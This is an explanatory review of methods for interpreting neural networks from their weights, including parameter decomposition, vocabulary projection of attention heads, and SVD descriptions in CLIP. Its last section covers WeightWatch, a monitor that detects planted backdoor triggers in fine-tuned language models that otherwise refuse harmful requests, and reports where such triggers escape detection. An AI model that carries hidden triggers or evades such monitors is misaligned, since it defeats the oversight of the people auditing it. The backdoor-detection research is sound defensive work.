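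They chose this example by hand, but they also measured how well a few eigenvectors predicted activations across SAE features, including in models with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, the average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. The result depended heavily on the SAE. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell by only about a tenth. A poor match between weights and features could therefore be due to poor features.

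Deeper networks are also harder to decompose. The 2024 version decomposed a two-layer digit classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With 300 dimensions, this can produce 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and the number grows exponentially with the number of layers. Pearce and colleagues thought this approach unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention.

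### Whether bilinear layers are a realistic choice

Leading language models don't use bilinear layers. Many use SwiGLU, which differs only in passing one of the two factors through a smooth nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues argue that switching to bilinear layers would reduce performance only slightly. In their six-layer story models, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337 and SwiGLU 1.321 on the same amount of data (lower is better). SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. With equal training time, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

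They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, by gradually removing the nonlinear function while fine-tuning on 400 million tokens. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a comparison model that had the same extra training without the change.

This is a reasonable answer for a developer willing to design a model for readability. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model someone else has trained, because conversion changes the weights the auditor needs to examine. Measuring loss also doesn't show that the converted model's eigenvectors mean anything. Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained to keep most weights at zero, have the same limitation for auditing.

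### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary architectures. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes that vector as a sum of simpler vectors, called components. The assumption is that a network needs only a few of its mechanisms for any given input, so most components could be removed for that input without changing the output.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, involving few directions in few layers, and as few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the output on each input. The method uses derivatives to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k largest contributors and trains them to reproduce what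 the full network does. This requires input data but no labels.

The first test used a toy model of superposition, the name for storing more features than a network has dimensions. The model squeezes five inputs into two dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network can represent five inputs in two dimensions tolerably well because few inputs are active at once. The right answer is five components, one for each column of the 2 × 5 matrix W. The SVD cannot return this answer because W has rank two and so has only two nonzero singular values. If language models also store more features than they have dimensions, a list of singular vectors from one matrix will leave some features out. Parameter decomposition can use more components than the rank of the matrix. Its components matched the correct columns with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, and 0.996 in a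 larger model with 40 inputs and ten dimensions. They were somewhat too short, at 89% and 94% of the correct length respectively.

The second toy network had 50 neurons but had to compute a separate function for each of 100 inputs. Braun and colleagues recovered a component for each function, although some components also contained traces of a second one. The method gave similar but messier results when they spread the neurons over two layers. It also needed a good value of k, the number of components active at once, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

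Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose k. They split each matrix into parts of the form UVᵀ, which read along V and write along U. A small trained network gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. Training then multiplies the part by a random amount

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between on and off. The output has to stay the same under these random changes, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero. As a result, a part should keep a high importance only if the network needs it for that input.

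On both superposition models, the cosine similarity rose to 1.000 and the parts had almost exactly the right length. The new version also succeeded where the attribution-based version failed, on a harder variant with an extra matrix in the middle that passes its two inputs through unchanged. It correctly found five parts for W and two for the extra matrix.

The two versions gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. The first split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. The second found 50 parts that are active together and seem to form a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the first result was an error caused by a poor choice of k, though they were initially unsure what the right answer was, even for a task they had designed. The second version can produce a similar error: if the penalty on importance is too strong, it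 also splits this matrix into roughly one part per function. Researchers can notice and correct a wrong setting on a toy network, but they may have no way to detect one on an unfamiliar model.

### From toy networks to language models

The 2026 version of the method, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter test. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training example, each reproducing the right output for that example alone. It would give the right output when only the important component was on, but it would be a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. Switching some of the other components back on would expose the problem, because they would interfere with the output. Random switching can miss the most damaging combinations, so the 2026 version also uses an optimiser to search for them during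 training.

They applied this to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever important. On average, 205 were important at each token. Allowing four times as many parts did not increase the number in use, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra capacity.

Some parts had easily described roles, such as one that responded to "and", "or" and "but". Others worked across several attention heads. For example, one pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens, and removing one member of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect. Taking the SVD of one head at a time would break up a mechanism like this.

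The decomposition was still far from exact. With only the important parts switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12% of its training compute. A longer search also found combinations of parts marked as unimportant that badly damaged the output. The difference from the original predictions (measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions) was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a standard, but they are unsure how much is enough.

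Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They took a part that is active on unfinished emoticons, such as a colon, and added the unembedding vector for "o" to its output direction, so that the model would complete the emoticon with that letter. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA with 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit on the surrounding text but worse on text in general. This suggests that editing a model using a decomposition of its weights can work about as well as training on a handful of examples, but the researchers picked a task that suited the decomposition. They also used the emoticon part to find LoRA's training examples, so both methods relied on the decomposition for labelling.

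*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts the largest of these demonstrations at about 10⁸ parameters, between one and three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public collections of SAEs. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since applied a related method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. They decompose activations and weights together and link each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. This helps choose among the many possible ways to split the weights, but the method again relies on features learned from activations.

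All versions of parameter decomposition need data but not labels. Like SAEs, they are likely to miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the training inputs.

### Recovering one mechanism at a time

Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version is the closest to a low-data method, and their edits to "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd" depended on it. It uses a few chosen inputs and a stream of general text, splits up only the weights needed for the chosen inputs, and leaves everything else in one large remainder. In effect, the chosen inputs serve as positive examples and the general text replaces labelled negatives.

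On the toy network with 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. In the four-layer language model, they targeted just the two import prompts and found 77 parts, 69 of which closely matched parts found by targeting one prompt at a time. Repeating the decomposition from a different random start gave similar results, whereas for the full decomposition of the same model, the average best match between random starts was only about 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be harmless, since a mechanism that uses several directions together can be split in many equivalent ways.

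Vigouroux and Sharkey needed more data for a broader target, web-styling code (CSS), but they recovered 1,638 parts with about 7% of the compute needed to decompose the whole model. A model made only from these parts behaved much like the original on CSS but performed badly on other programming languages and on English.

With very few target inputs, the procedure can merge separate mechanisms because it cannot distinguish parts that are always active together on those inputs. The two import prompts activate 1,708 parts in the full decomposition and 77 in the targeted one.

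The method can also miss duplicate mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy transformer that learned two separate ways to copy a number, each sufficient on its own. The decomposition left many of the relevant attention parts in the remainder, because it could reproduce the output without them. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS experiment. Anyone trying to remove a dangerous behaviour could therefore delete one mechanism and leave another working. Like a probe, the method needs an example of the behaviour.

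### The neural tangent kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried a different way of getting from weights to features. The empirical neural tangent kernel measures whether small changes to the weights would affect the network's output on two inputs in a similar way. For an output f and inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂W_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂W_μ),

summed over every weight W_μ. Each eigenvector of K assigns a number to every input in a dataset, so researchers can compare it directly with a feature's values on the same inputs.

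Lin tested the method on a small network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 29. Earlier work had shown that such networks solve the problem with waves of different frequencies. The 56 strongest eigenvectors contained the waves for the separate inputs almost perfectly, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28 for the first input. The next 56 contained the waves for the sum, with an overlap of 26.5, while random vectors scored about 1.8. The first match was present before training because it comes from the structure of the data and the architecture, so only the second is good evidence that the method detects something learned. Lin also recovered the known waves in a one-layer transformer.

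Lin took 25 eigenvectors from each of the 18 layers of Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using 1,024 short passages of text. The best eigenvector beat the best PCA direction on 13 of 14 grammatical features, such as whether the next word is a noun or a plural. This is a version of the modest claim, in which labels are used to choose among 450 candidates. But Lin used half of the passages, or 512 labelled examples, to choose, which is many more than would be available in a low-data setting. The results are also correlational, since Lin did not test whether intervening on these features would change the model's output.

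## Inspection of the weight matrices in ordinary transformers

Nobody has worked out the whole algorithm of an ordinary language model, so researchers have no known answer to compare its directions with. The cheapest way to give a direction a meaning is to multiply it by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with activations, and read the tokens with the highest scores. If v is the direction and u_t is the unembedding's row for token t, then

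score(t) = u_t · v.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses the term "vocabulary projection" for interpreting a direction by the tokens that the unembedding scores highest for it. If those tokens are "cm", "kg" and "inches", the direction probably has something to do with measurement. The method relies on the unembedding being able to decode vectors from anywhere in the model. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, but training only requires the unembedding to work on the last layer's output.

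A coherent list of top tokens is good evidence of an interpretable feature only if lists from random directions are clearly less coherent. Even a random direction has top tokens, and some may be related to each other because related tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors. For example, a random direction that gives "kilogram" a high score will probably give "kg" one too.

### From parameters to words

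Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this reading from a few kinds of parameters to all the weight matrices of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For an attention head, they combine the value and output matrices into one matrix, W_VO, and multiply it on both sides by the embedding matrix E, which has one row per token:

M = E W_VO Eᵀ.

Each entry of M estimates, for a pair of tokens, how strongly the head promotes the second token when it attends to the first.

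Much of Dar and colleagues' evidence consisted of examples. From GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads, they hand-picked a few whose top token pairs involved gender, geography or parts of words. For feed-forward layers, they compared the top 100 tokens of each neuron's input and output vectors. They printed examples only from the roughly 5% of neurons whose two lists overlapped by at least 15%.

Two of their tests were more systematic. In the first, on 60 film reviews, the top tokens of the layer's most active parameters overlapped more with those of the residual stream than with those of a randomly chosen state. The second compared two copies of BERT, another language model, trained from different random starting weights. After projection onto the vocabulary, the parameters of each layer tended to match those of the same layer in the other copy. Without the projection, the matches looked random.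 This is better evidence than a readable list, because coincidental word lists would not be expected to line up by layer.

Dar and colleagues also tried something close to a search with almost no labels. They averaged the embeddings of a few words on one topic, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranked all the feed-forward vectors by their dot product with the average. They found vectors for measurement, programming and animals, but a few good matches don't show how well those vectors would detect the topic in running text.

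Another experiment used the shared vocabulary to feed GPT-2 medium's activations into the top layers of a smaller GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Three of 11 runs reached about 70% accuracy, and the rest did no better than the 50% expected by chance. If the method worked reliably, labels collected for one model could be used for another.

Also in 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected the singular vectors of attention and feed-forward matrices onto the vocabulary and had a language model interpret the results. They called these decompositions "highly interpretable" in the title of their post. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, object that this method does not show which inputs a head maps to which outputs. For example, a list of capital cities could come from a head that turns countries into capitals or from one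 that copies capitals already in the text.

Researchers have since applied the SVD to most parts of the transformer. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes it as a training-free replacement for SAEs and transcoders in feed-forward layers. *Beyond Components* uses it to split individual heads and feed-forward layers into separate computations on standard test tasks. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the unembedding, without running the model, to find the main directions along which the model chooses between words.

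### Inferring what an attention head does

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, uses nearly the same token-pair matrix as Dar and colleagues, but replaces Eᵀ with the unembedding because many models have separate input and output vectors for each token. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, Elhelo and Geva take a list of pairs such as France and Paris and look up each country's row in the matrix. They count the head as performing the relation if the right capital is among the row's ten highest entries (25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies) for at least 15% of the countries. Ten tokens are about 0.02% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, so 15% is far above chance. They also compared possible cutoffs with the scores of heads with random weights.

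They tested 20 relations on six models. To see whether the scores matched what the heads do on real text, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted the expected word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the original scores and the scores on these prompts was 0.85 for countries and capitals, 0.86 for words and their opposites, 0.45 for works and their locations, and 0.36 for words and their last letters. For last letters, it rose to 0.67 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

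Removing heads gave stronger evidence. Pythia 12B named the right capital 97% of the time. Switching off the highest-scoring heads for that relation reduced this to 0%, while accuracy on other relations stayed at about 90%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Removal was less selective for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger", where it lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. The experiments removed up to 150 heads at a time, so they support the ranking of heads better than they support claims about any single head.

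Elhelo and Geva also recovered all the heads that earlier studies had identified as copying names or supplying capitals in two small GPT-2 models. They found 71 more heads with similar scores. Some of these may do the same job on other prompts, but a high score from the weights alone does not establish that.

A list of country-capital pairs is a small set of labelled examples, although nobody has to run them through the model to compute the score. Elhelo and Geva took their pairs from existing datasets and ChatGPT and checked the generated ones by hand. To describe a head without choosing a relation in advance, they first find the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head amplifies most:

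amplification(t) = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖,

where e_t is the token's embedding. They then list the five tokens that each one maps to most strongly and ask GPT-4o whether there is a pattern. It found one in 62% of heads across GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60 to 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20 to 60% in the early and last ones. In a comparison with human judgement, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern 80% of the time.

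The results depend heavily on how a researcher selects the tokens. Dar and colleagues used the highest entries anywhere in the matrix, which favours tokens with long embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the pairs chosen this way barely overlapped with the pairs chosen by amplification (an average overlap of 0.01, where 1 means identical sets). Two researchers could therefore give the same head different descriptions, each accurate for the tokens they looked at.

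### Describing singular vectors in CLIP

Gentile and colleagues use richer descriptions than a list of nearest words. Their method, SITH, takes the SVD of each head's combined value-output matrix, as in the earlier example of CLIP's "pink red" direction. It then describes each singular vector as a weighted sum of several concepts, with no negative weights. If a vector stands for a red apple and the list of concepts contains only "red" and "apple", a search for the nearest concept would return one and miss the other.

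They project the singular vector into the space that CLIP's images and captions share. An algorithm called COMP then picks concepts one at a time from ConceptNet, a database with 1.35 million entries. The first pick is the concept closest to the vector. After each pick, the algorithm recalculates the weights of all the chosen concepts and finds the residual r, the part of the vector that they don't yet account for. Its next choice is the concept γ with the highest

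r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen).

When λ = 0, the score depends only on how well a candidate matches the residual. Suppose one candidate has a match of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.1 to the earlier choices, and another has a match of 0.25 and a similarity of 0.6. The first scores higher at λ = 0. At λ = 0.3, the value Gentile and colleagues mostly use, the scores are 0.33 and 0.43, so the second scores higher.

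Fidelity was the cosine similarity between the original vector and the weighted sum, and GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of each set of concepts from 1 to 5. Choosing the nearest concepts gave coherent sets that reconstructed the vector poorly, even with 50 concepts. Choosing for fit alone gave good reconstructions from largely unrelated concepts. COMP balanced fidelity and coherence better, although it did not fully reconstruct every vector. Both scores were highest in the last layer and lower in the three before it.

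The coherence rating is weaker evidence than the fidelity score because COMP selects for coherence. This selection can also make a description seem more coherent than the vector is. In the head for colours, the input direction paired with "pink red" is labelled "yellowish", but the concept with the largest weight in its description is "ground zeroes".

A large pool of concepts also makes a good chance fit more likely. The shared space of this CLIP model has 768 dimensions. If the 1.35 million concept vectors pointed in random directions, the closest one to any given vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18. Choosing concepts only for fit would then reconstruct even a random vector with a similarity of about 0.4 using five concepts and 0.9 using 50. Real concept vectors are much less evenly spread, so they should fit a random vector less well. Even so, a high score with 50 concepts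 means little without a comparison with random vectors.

In a more direct test, Gentile and colleagues replaced the output directions of the last layer's heads with versions rebuilt from the directions' descriptions. CLIP's image classification accuracy hardly changed on several benchmarks. The descriptions therefore kept most of what those tasks need from that layer, although the test would not have revealed errors in directions that the tasks rarely use.

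### Editing CLIP with the descriptions

Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. CLIP's accuracy is 73.5% overall but 47.9% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background it classifies least accurately. Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how closely the description of each of the 4,096 singular vectors in the last four layers related to background or location. They then set the singular values of the related vectors to zero, which raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6% and overall accuracy to 82.7%. Removing the same number of vectors at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, so the gain depended on which vectors were removed.

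TextSpan, which labels whole heads from their activations on a large set of images, reached 68.0% accuracy on the worst group, 2.6 percentage points below SITH. Weights can therefore replace unlabelled images on this task with no loss of accuracy. SITH's advantage may not come from using weights, because it also removes single directions while TextSpan removes entire heads. The comparison did not include a probe trained on labelled backgrounds. Someone also had to know beforehand that backgrounds were the problem.

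Other edits had much smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to improve classification by strengthening the vectors whose descriptions resembled a task's categories and weakening the rest. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random changes slightly lowered accuracy on all three, so the descriptions probably contain some information about the tasks, but not enough to help much.

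They also tried to edit CLIP so that it would return safe results to unsafe queries. The share of unsafe text queries that found the matching safe image in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the share of unsafe image queries that found the matching safe caption rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose from a different version of CLIP, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Descriptions of violence or nudity were evidently not enough to find the directions that the searches depended on. One possible reason is that feed-forward layers or earlier heads, which the edit did not change, carry much of this content.

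### Strong and weak singular values

SITH covers every singular vector of a head, but many analyses keep only the few with the largest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* shows that this risks discarding what the model has learned. It compares the singular values of trained transformers' weight matrices with those of random matrices and treats departures from the random pattern as signs of learning. The largest singular values depart from it, as expected, but so do the smallest. The singular vectors for both the largest and smallest values also overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations.

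A short list of top singular vectors could therefore leave out directions that the model learned. Keeping the full list is easy for a single head, which has only 64 singular vectors in the CLIP model, but it leaves more vectors to describe.

Describing features found in the weights can still require text. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) takes the top three singular vectors from each of a head's four matrices and treats each vector's two signs as separate features, which gives 12,288 features in a model with 512 heads. To describe them, the study ran five million tokens of text through the model and gave a language model the 16 passages that activated each feature most.

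### Reading SAE and transcoder features from their weights

Transcoders and SAEs provide another set of directions to describe. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoder features with a method called WeightLens, which needs neither a body of text nor a language model to write the descriptions. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream. WeightLens multiplies the encoder vector by the token embeddings and keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average. It then adds the tokens of any earlier-layer features that have unusually strong connections to the feature. Finally, it runs the candidate tokens through the model and discards any that don't activate the feature.

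The last step matters because many connections in the weights are noise. It also limits the method to features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, such features were rarest in the middle layers.

For features tied to tokens, WeightLens's descriptions were about as good as activation-based ones, or better. In one test, a language model wrote sentences to fit each description, and the evaluation measured whether those sentences activated the feature. WeightLens generally scored higher on this test. Activation-based descriptions scored higher on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on unrelated text. A description such as "the word *for*" can be correct but incomplete if the feature also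 responds to something that depends on context. All the methods scored poorly at predicting how a feature changes the model's output.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a companion method that traces which earlier tokens activated the feature. The smaller version needs 24 million tokens of text, and the method worked best with 2.3 billion. It also uses a language model to write the descriptions. Activation-based descriptions were also poor for many of these features, so they are hard to describe not only because of the limits of reading weights.

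Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted how many SAE features have a clear meaning in terms of tokens. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. A feature passed if its top ten tokens were spelled similarly and had similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

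The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. If the three tests were independent, 12.5% would pass. Moving the cutoffs to the 25th percentile raises the average for Gemma-2-2B to 50.4%, and moving them to the 75th lowers it to 9.9%. The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers predict output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. By multiplying the encoder by the embedding matrix, Liu and Deng found that many early features instead match input tokens, which the unembedding matrix alone would not reveal.

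Liu and Deng tested whether the readable features affect the output by removing them one at a time on prompts that activated them strongly. The score of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing an unreadable feature of similar size at the same position changed that token's score by only 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favours the readable features, because they chose each token for its match with the readable feature's decoder. However, removing the readable features also had a larger effect on the predictions as a whole, a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of token.

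Features can matter even if they don't correspond to any readable token. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that strongly direct the next layer's attention, whether readable or not. Removing one of these features typically changed that attention at least nine times as much as removing a comparable feature. A search for readable tokens alone would have missed many of them.

### The data behind the descriptions

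None of these methods needs labelled activations, but most rely on data at some point.

| Source | Data to obtain the directions | Data to describe or select them |
|---|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues | None | None; a person reads the tokens |
| Elhelo and Geva | None | Lists of word pairs, or GPT-4o |
| Gentile and colleagues | None | 1.35 million concepts, CLIP's text encoder, an average over a large image collection, and GPT-5-mini for most edits |
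| *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* | None | Five million tokens and a language model |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | The transcoder's training text | Single tokens run through the model |
| Liu and Deng | The SAE's training text | Features inspected by hand to set the cutoffs |

In SITH, Gentile and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each singular vector before looking for concepts, because CLIP's images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space. They computed this average over CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, but a much smaller sample would probably do, since only an average is needed.

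Language models are a less obvious source of data. When GPT-5-mini selects the descriptions that concern backgrounds, it supplies knowledge that a researcher would otherwise provide through labels. This takes little effort for common concepts, but a language model may be less reliable on specialised ones.

Liu and Deng used Llama-3-70B as a judge and found that it agreed closely with their tests (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they gave the judge only top tokens from the same lists that the tests had used, and their sample left out borderline features, which passed one or two of the three tests. The result therefore shows that the tests identify coherent word lists, but not that a list describes what the feature does.

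The available words limit what any of these methods can find. Elhelo and Geva note that pairs of single tokens can't express idioms or features that track a word's position. SITH's much larger vocabulary helps, but someone still has to choose its contents. Gentile and colleagues point out that two smaller concept lists from earlier work leave out unsafe terms. With either list, COMP would describe a direction for violence using the closest harmless concepts, so a researcher trying to remove violent content would have no reason to select that direction.

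## Experiments on behaviours added by fine-tuning

Researchers can fine-tune a full-sized language model to add a behaviour, then check whether a weight-derived direction responds to it. Because they chose the behaviour, they know what the method should find. They can also subtract the original model's weights, which leaves only the change made by fine-tuning. Both are large advantages over inspecting an ordinary weight matrix. However, behaviours added this way may be easier to find than those that arise by accident or that someone has hidden carefully.

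### Why a weight difference should contain the behaviour

Suppose training adjusts a matrix W to lower the loss on a single input x. At step i, the gradient with respect to W is gᵢxᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Because x is the same every time, T steps of size η change the matrix by

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)xᵀ.

This matrix has one input direction and one output direction, and the SVD would return both. Zhong and Raghunathan use this calculation to give an intuition for their method. Real fine-tuning adds up many such matrices, from different examples and token positions. Matrices from examples that share a trigger and require the same change in the output should reinforce each other, while unrelated ones partly cancel.

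A behaviour that is frequent and uniform in the training data should therefore produce a large singular value, but a rare behaviour in a varied dataset might not. If 20 other themes each change the matrix more than the backdoor does, the backdoor's direction will not be among the top 20.

### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes the weight difference for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. It monitors the top 20 output directions of each difference, or 40 per layer.

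To calibrate, WeightWatch next runs ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model, computes the cosine similarity between each direction and each token's activation, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. After calibration, it flags any input with a token more than 0.01 outside the recorded range on any direction, then widens the range to include the new value. The detection rates therefore apply to triggers that the monitor has not processed before. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and skip the last three layers.

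They also derive a bound on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary chats and a new one arrives from the same source. Each of the n chats is equally likely to have the highest value on a given direction, so the new chat sets a record high with probability 1/n and a record low with probability 1/n. Adding this up over t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about

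2t/n.

A 32-layer model without its last three layers has 1,160 directions. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated on 45,000 of their 50,000 chats, so the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 5%, or 10% counting the two sets of ranges separately. The measured rates were around 1% or lower. The 0.01 margin accounts for some of the gap. The bound also adds up the directions' false-alarm rates as if no two directions ever gave a false alarm on the same chat, but an unusual chat probably falls outside several ranges at once. The bound applies only to traffic that resembles the calibration chats, and it doesn't show whether a trigger will fall outside the ranges.

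### Detection of planted triggers

The backdoored test models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Some were trained with LoRA, some with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and some with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using poisoned human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan trained only the fully fine-tuned models themselves.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
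|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | A phrase giving the year | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | A phrase naming a company | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 99% | 1.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 56% | 1.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 73% | 1.0% |
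| PPO | A secret string | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Results may be better on LoRA partly because a LoRA update can change a matrix along only a few directions, while full fine-tuning can change it along thousands. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives the rank in the published recipe for these LoRA backdoors as eight. A list of 20 singular vectors would then include the whole change to the matrix.

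The LoRA model with three alternative triggers was an exception. Zhong and Raghunathan blamed its trigger words, two of which were common in the calibration chats, and trained a replacement with rarer ones. The share of triggered prompts flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words are at best part of the explanation.

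With full fine-tuning, scores for individual checkpoints ranged from 8% to 100%. Some of the low scores came from checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, before the backdoors took hold at around step 250, so they are not real failures. Leaving those checkpoints out raises the average from 56% to 72% for two words together and from 73% to 80% for either of two words. Even so, one training run scored 79% at step 300, 17% at step 400 and 41% at step 500. An auditor usually has a single model and cannot know which of these cases it resembles.

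On the five PPO models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared WeightWatch with two other detectors, allowing each at most 2% false alarms. WeightWatch caught between 99% and 100% of triggered prompts on every model. The first of the other detectors measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's in the middle layer. It caught 97% and 96% on two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% on the other three. Safety training also moves activations, and the size of the difference does not reveal its cause. On the model where this detector caught 12% of harmful prompts with the trigger, it flagged 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Separate directions avoid this problem because each can respond to a different cause.

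The second alternative, BEAT, tests whether adding the user's text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. It caught 17% on one model and 1% or less on the others. Ordinary instructions, such as a request to summarise the text above, can also stop a refusal, so BEAT flags them as triggers. BEAT's developers had measured false alarms on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used a much more varied mix of chats. The comparison therefore shows that BEAT performs badly on varied chats, but not that it fails in the setting it was built for.

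One of these five models is the one on which PCA needed many triggered prompts and failed with ten. The twelfth singular vector of the fourth layer's attention difference separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and computing this vector required no triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan also built two directions from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as to say something usual or something unusual. These directions separated harmful prompts from benign ones but could not fully separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The comparison illustrates how weights can help when positive examples are rare. However, someone who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to choose the twelfth vector over the others. WeightWatch avoids this choice by monitoring every direction at once.

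### Unlearned topics and released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. WeightWatch flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter in one model, 95% of those on harmful requests in another, and 36% of those on hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third. False alarms stayed below 2%. But for these tests they used GPT-4o-mini to remove the unlearned topic from the calibration chats, which an auditor who didn't know the topic could not do. If the topic came up during calibration, the recorded ranges would widen and the monitor would stop flagging it.

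For open-ended audits, they used this widening by reading the chats that had set the records. "Hogwarts" appeared in 72 of these chats for the Harry Potter model, and in four or fewer for each of five other models.

Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million chats through three ordinary instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used a language model to summarise clusters of the record-setting chats and, because the clusters were noisy, counted keywords to confirm them. "Midjourney", the name of an image generator, appeared in 83 record-setting chats for OLMo, 47 for Qwen and 27 for Llama. "Equation" appeared in 57 for Llama and fewer than 25 for each of the others. All three models received the same chats, so these differences probably come from the models. The evidence for a reported focus on Chinese ideology in Qwen is weak, because the Chinese word for "socialism"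 appeared in 15 chats for Qwen, 11 for OLMo and ten for Llama.

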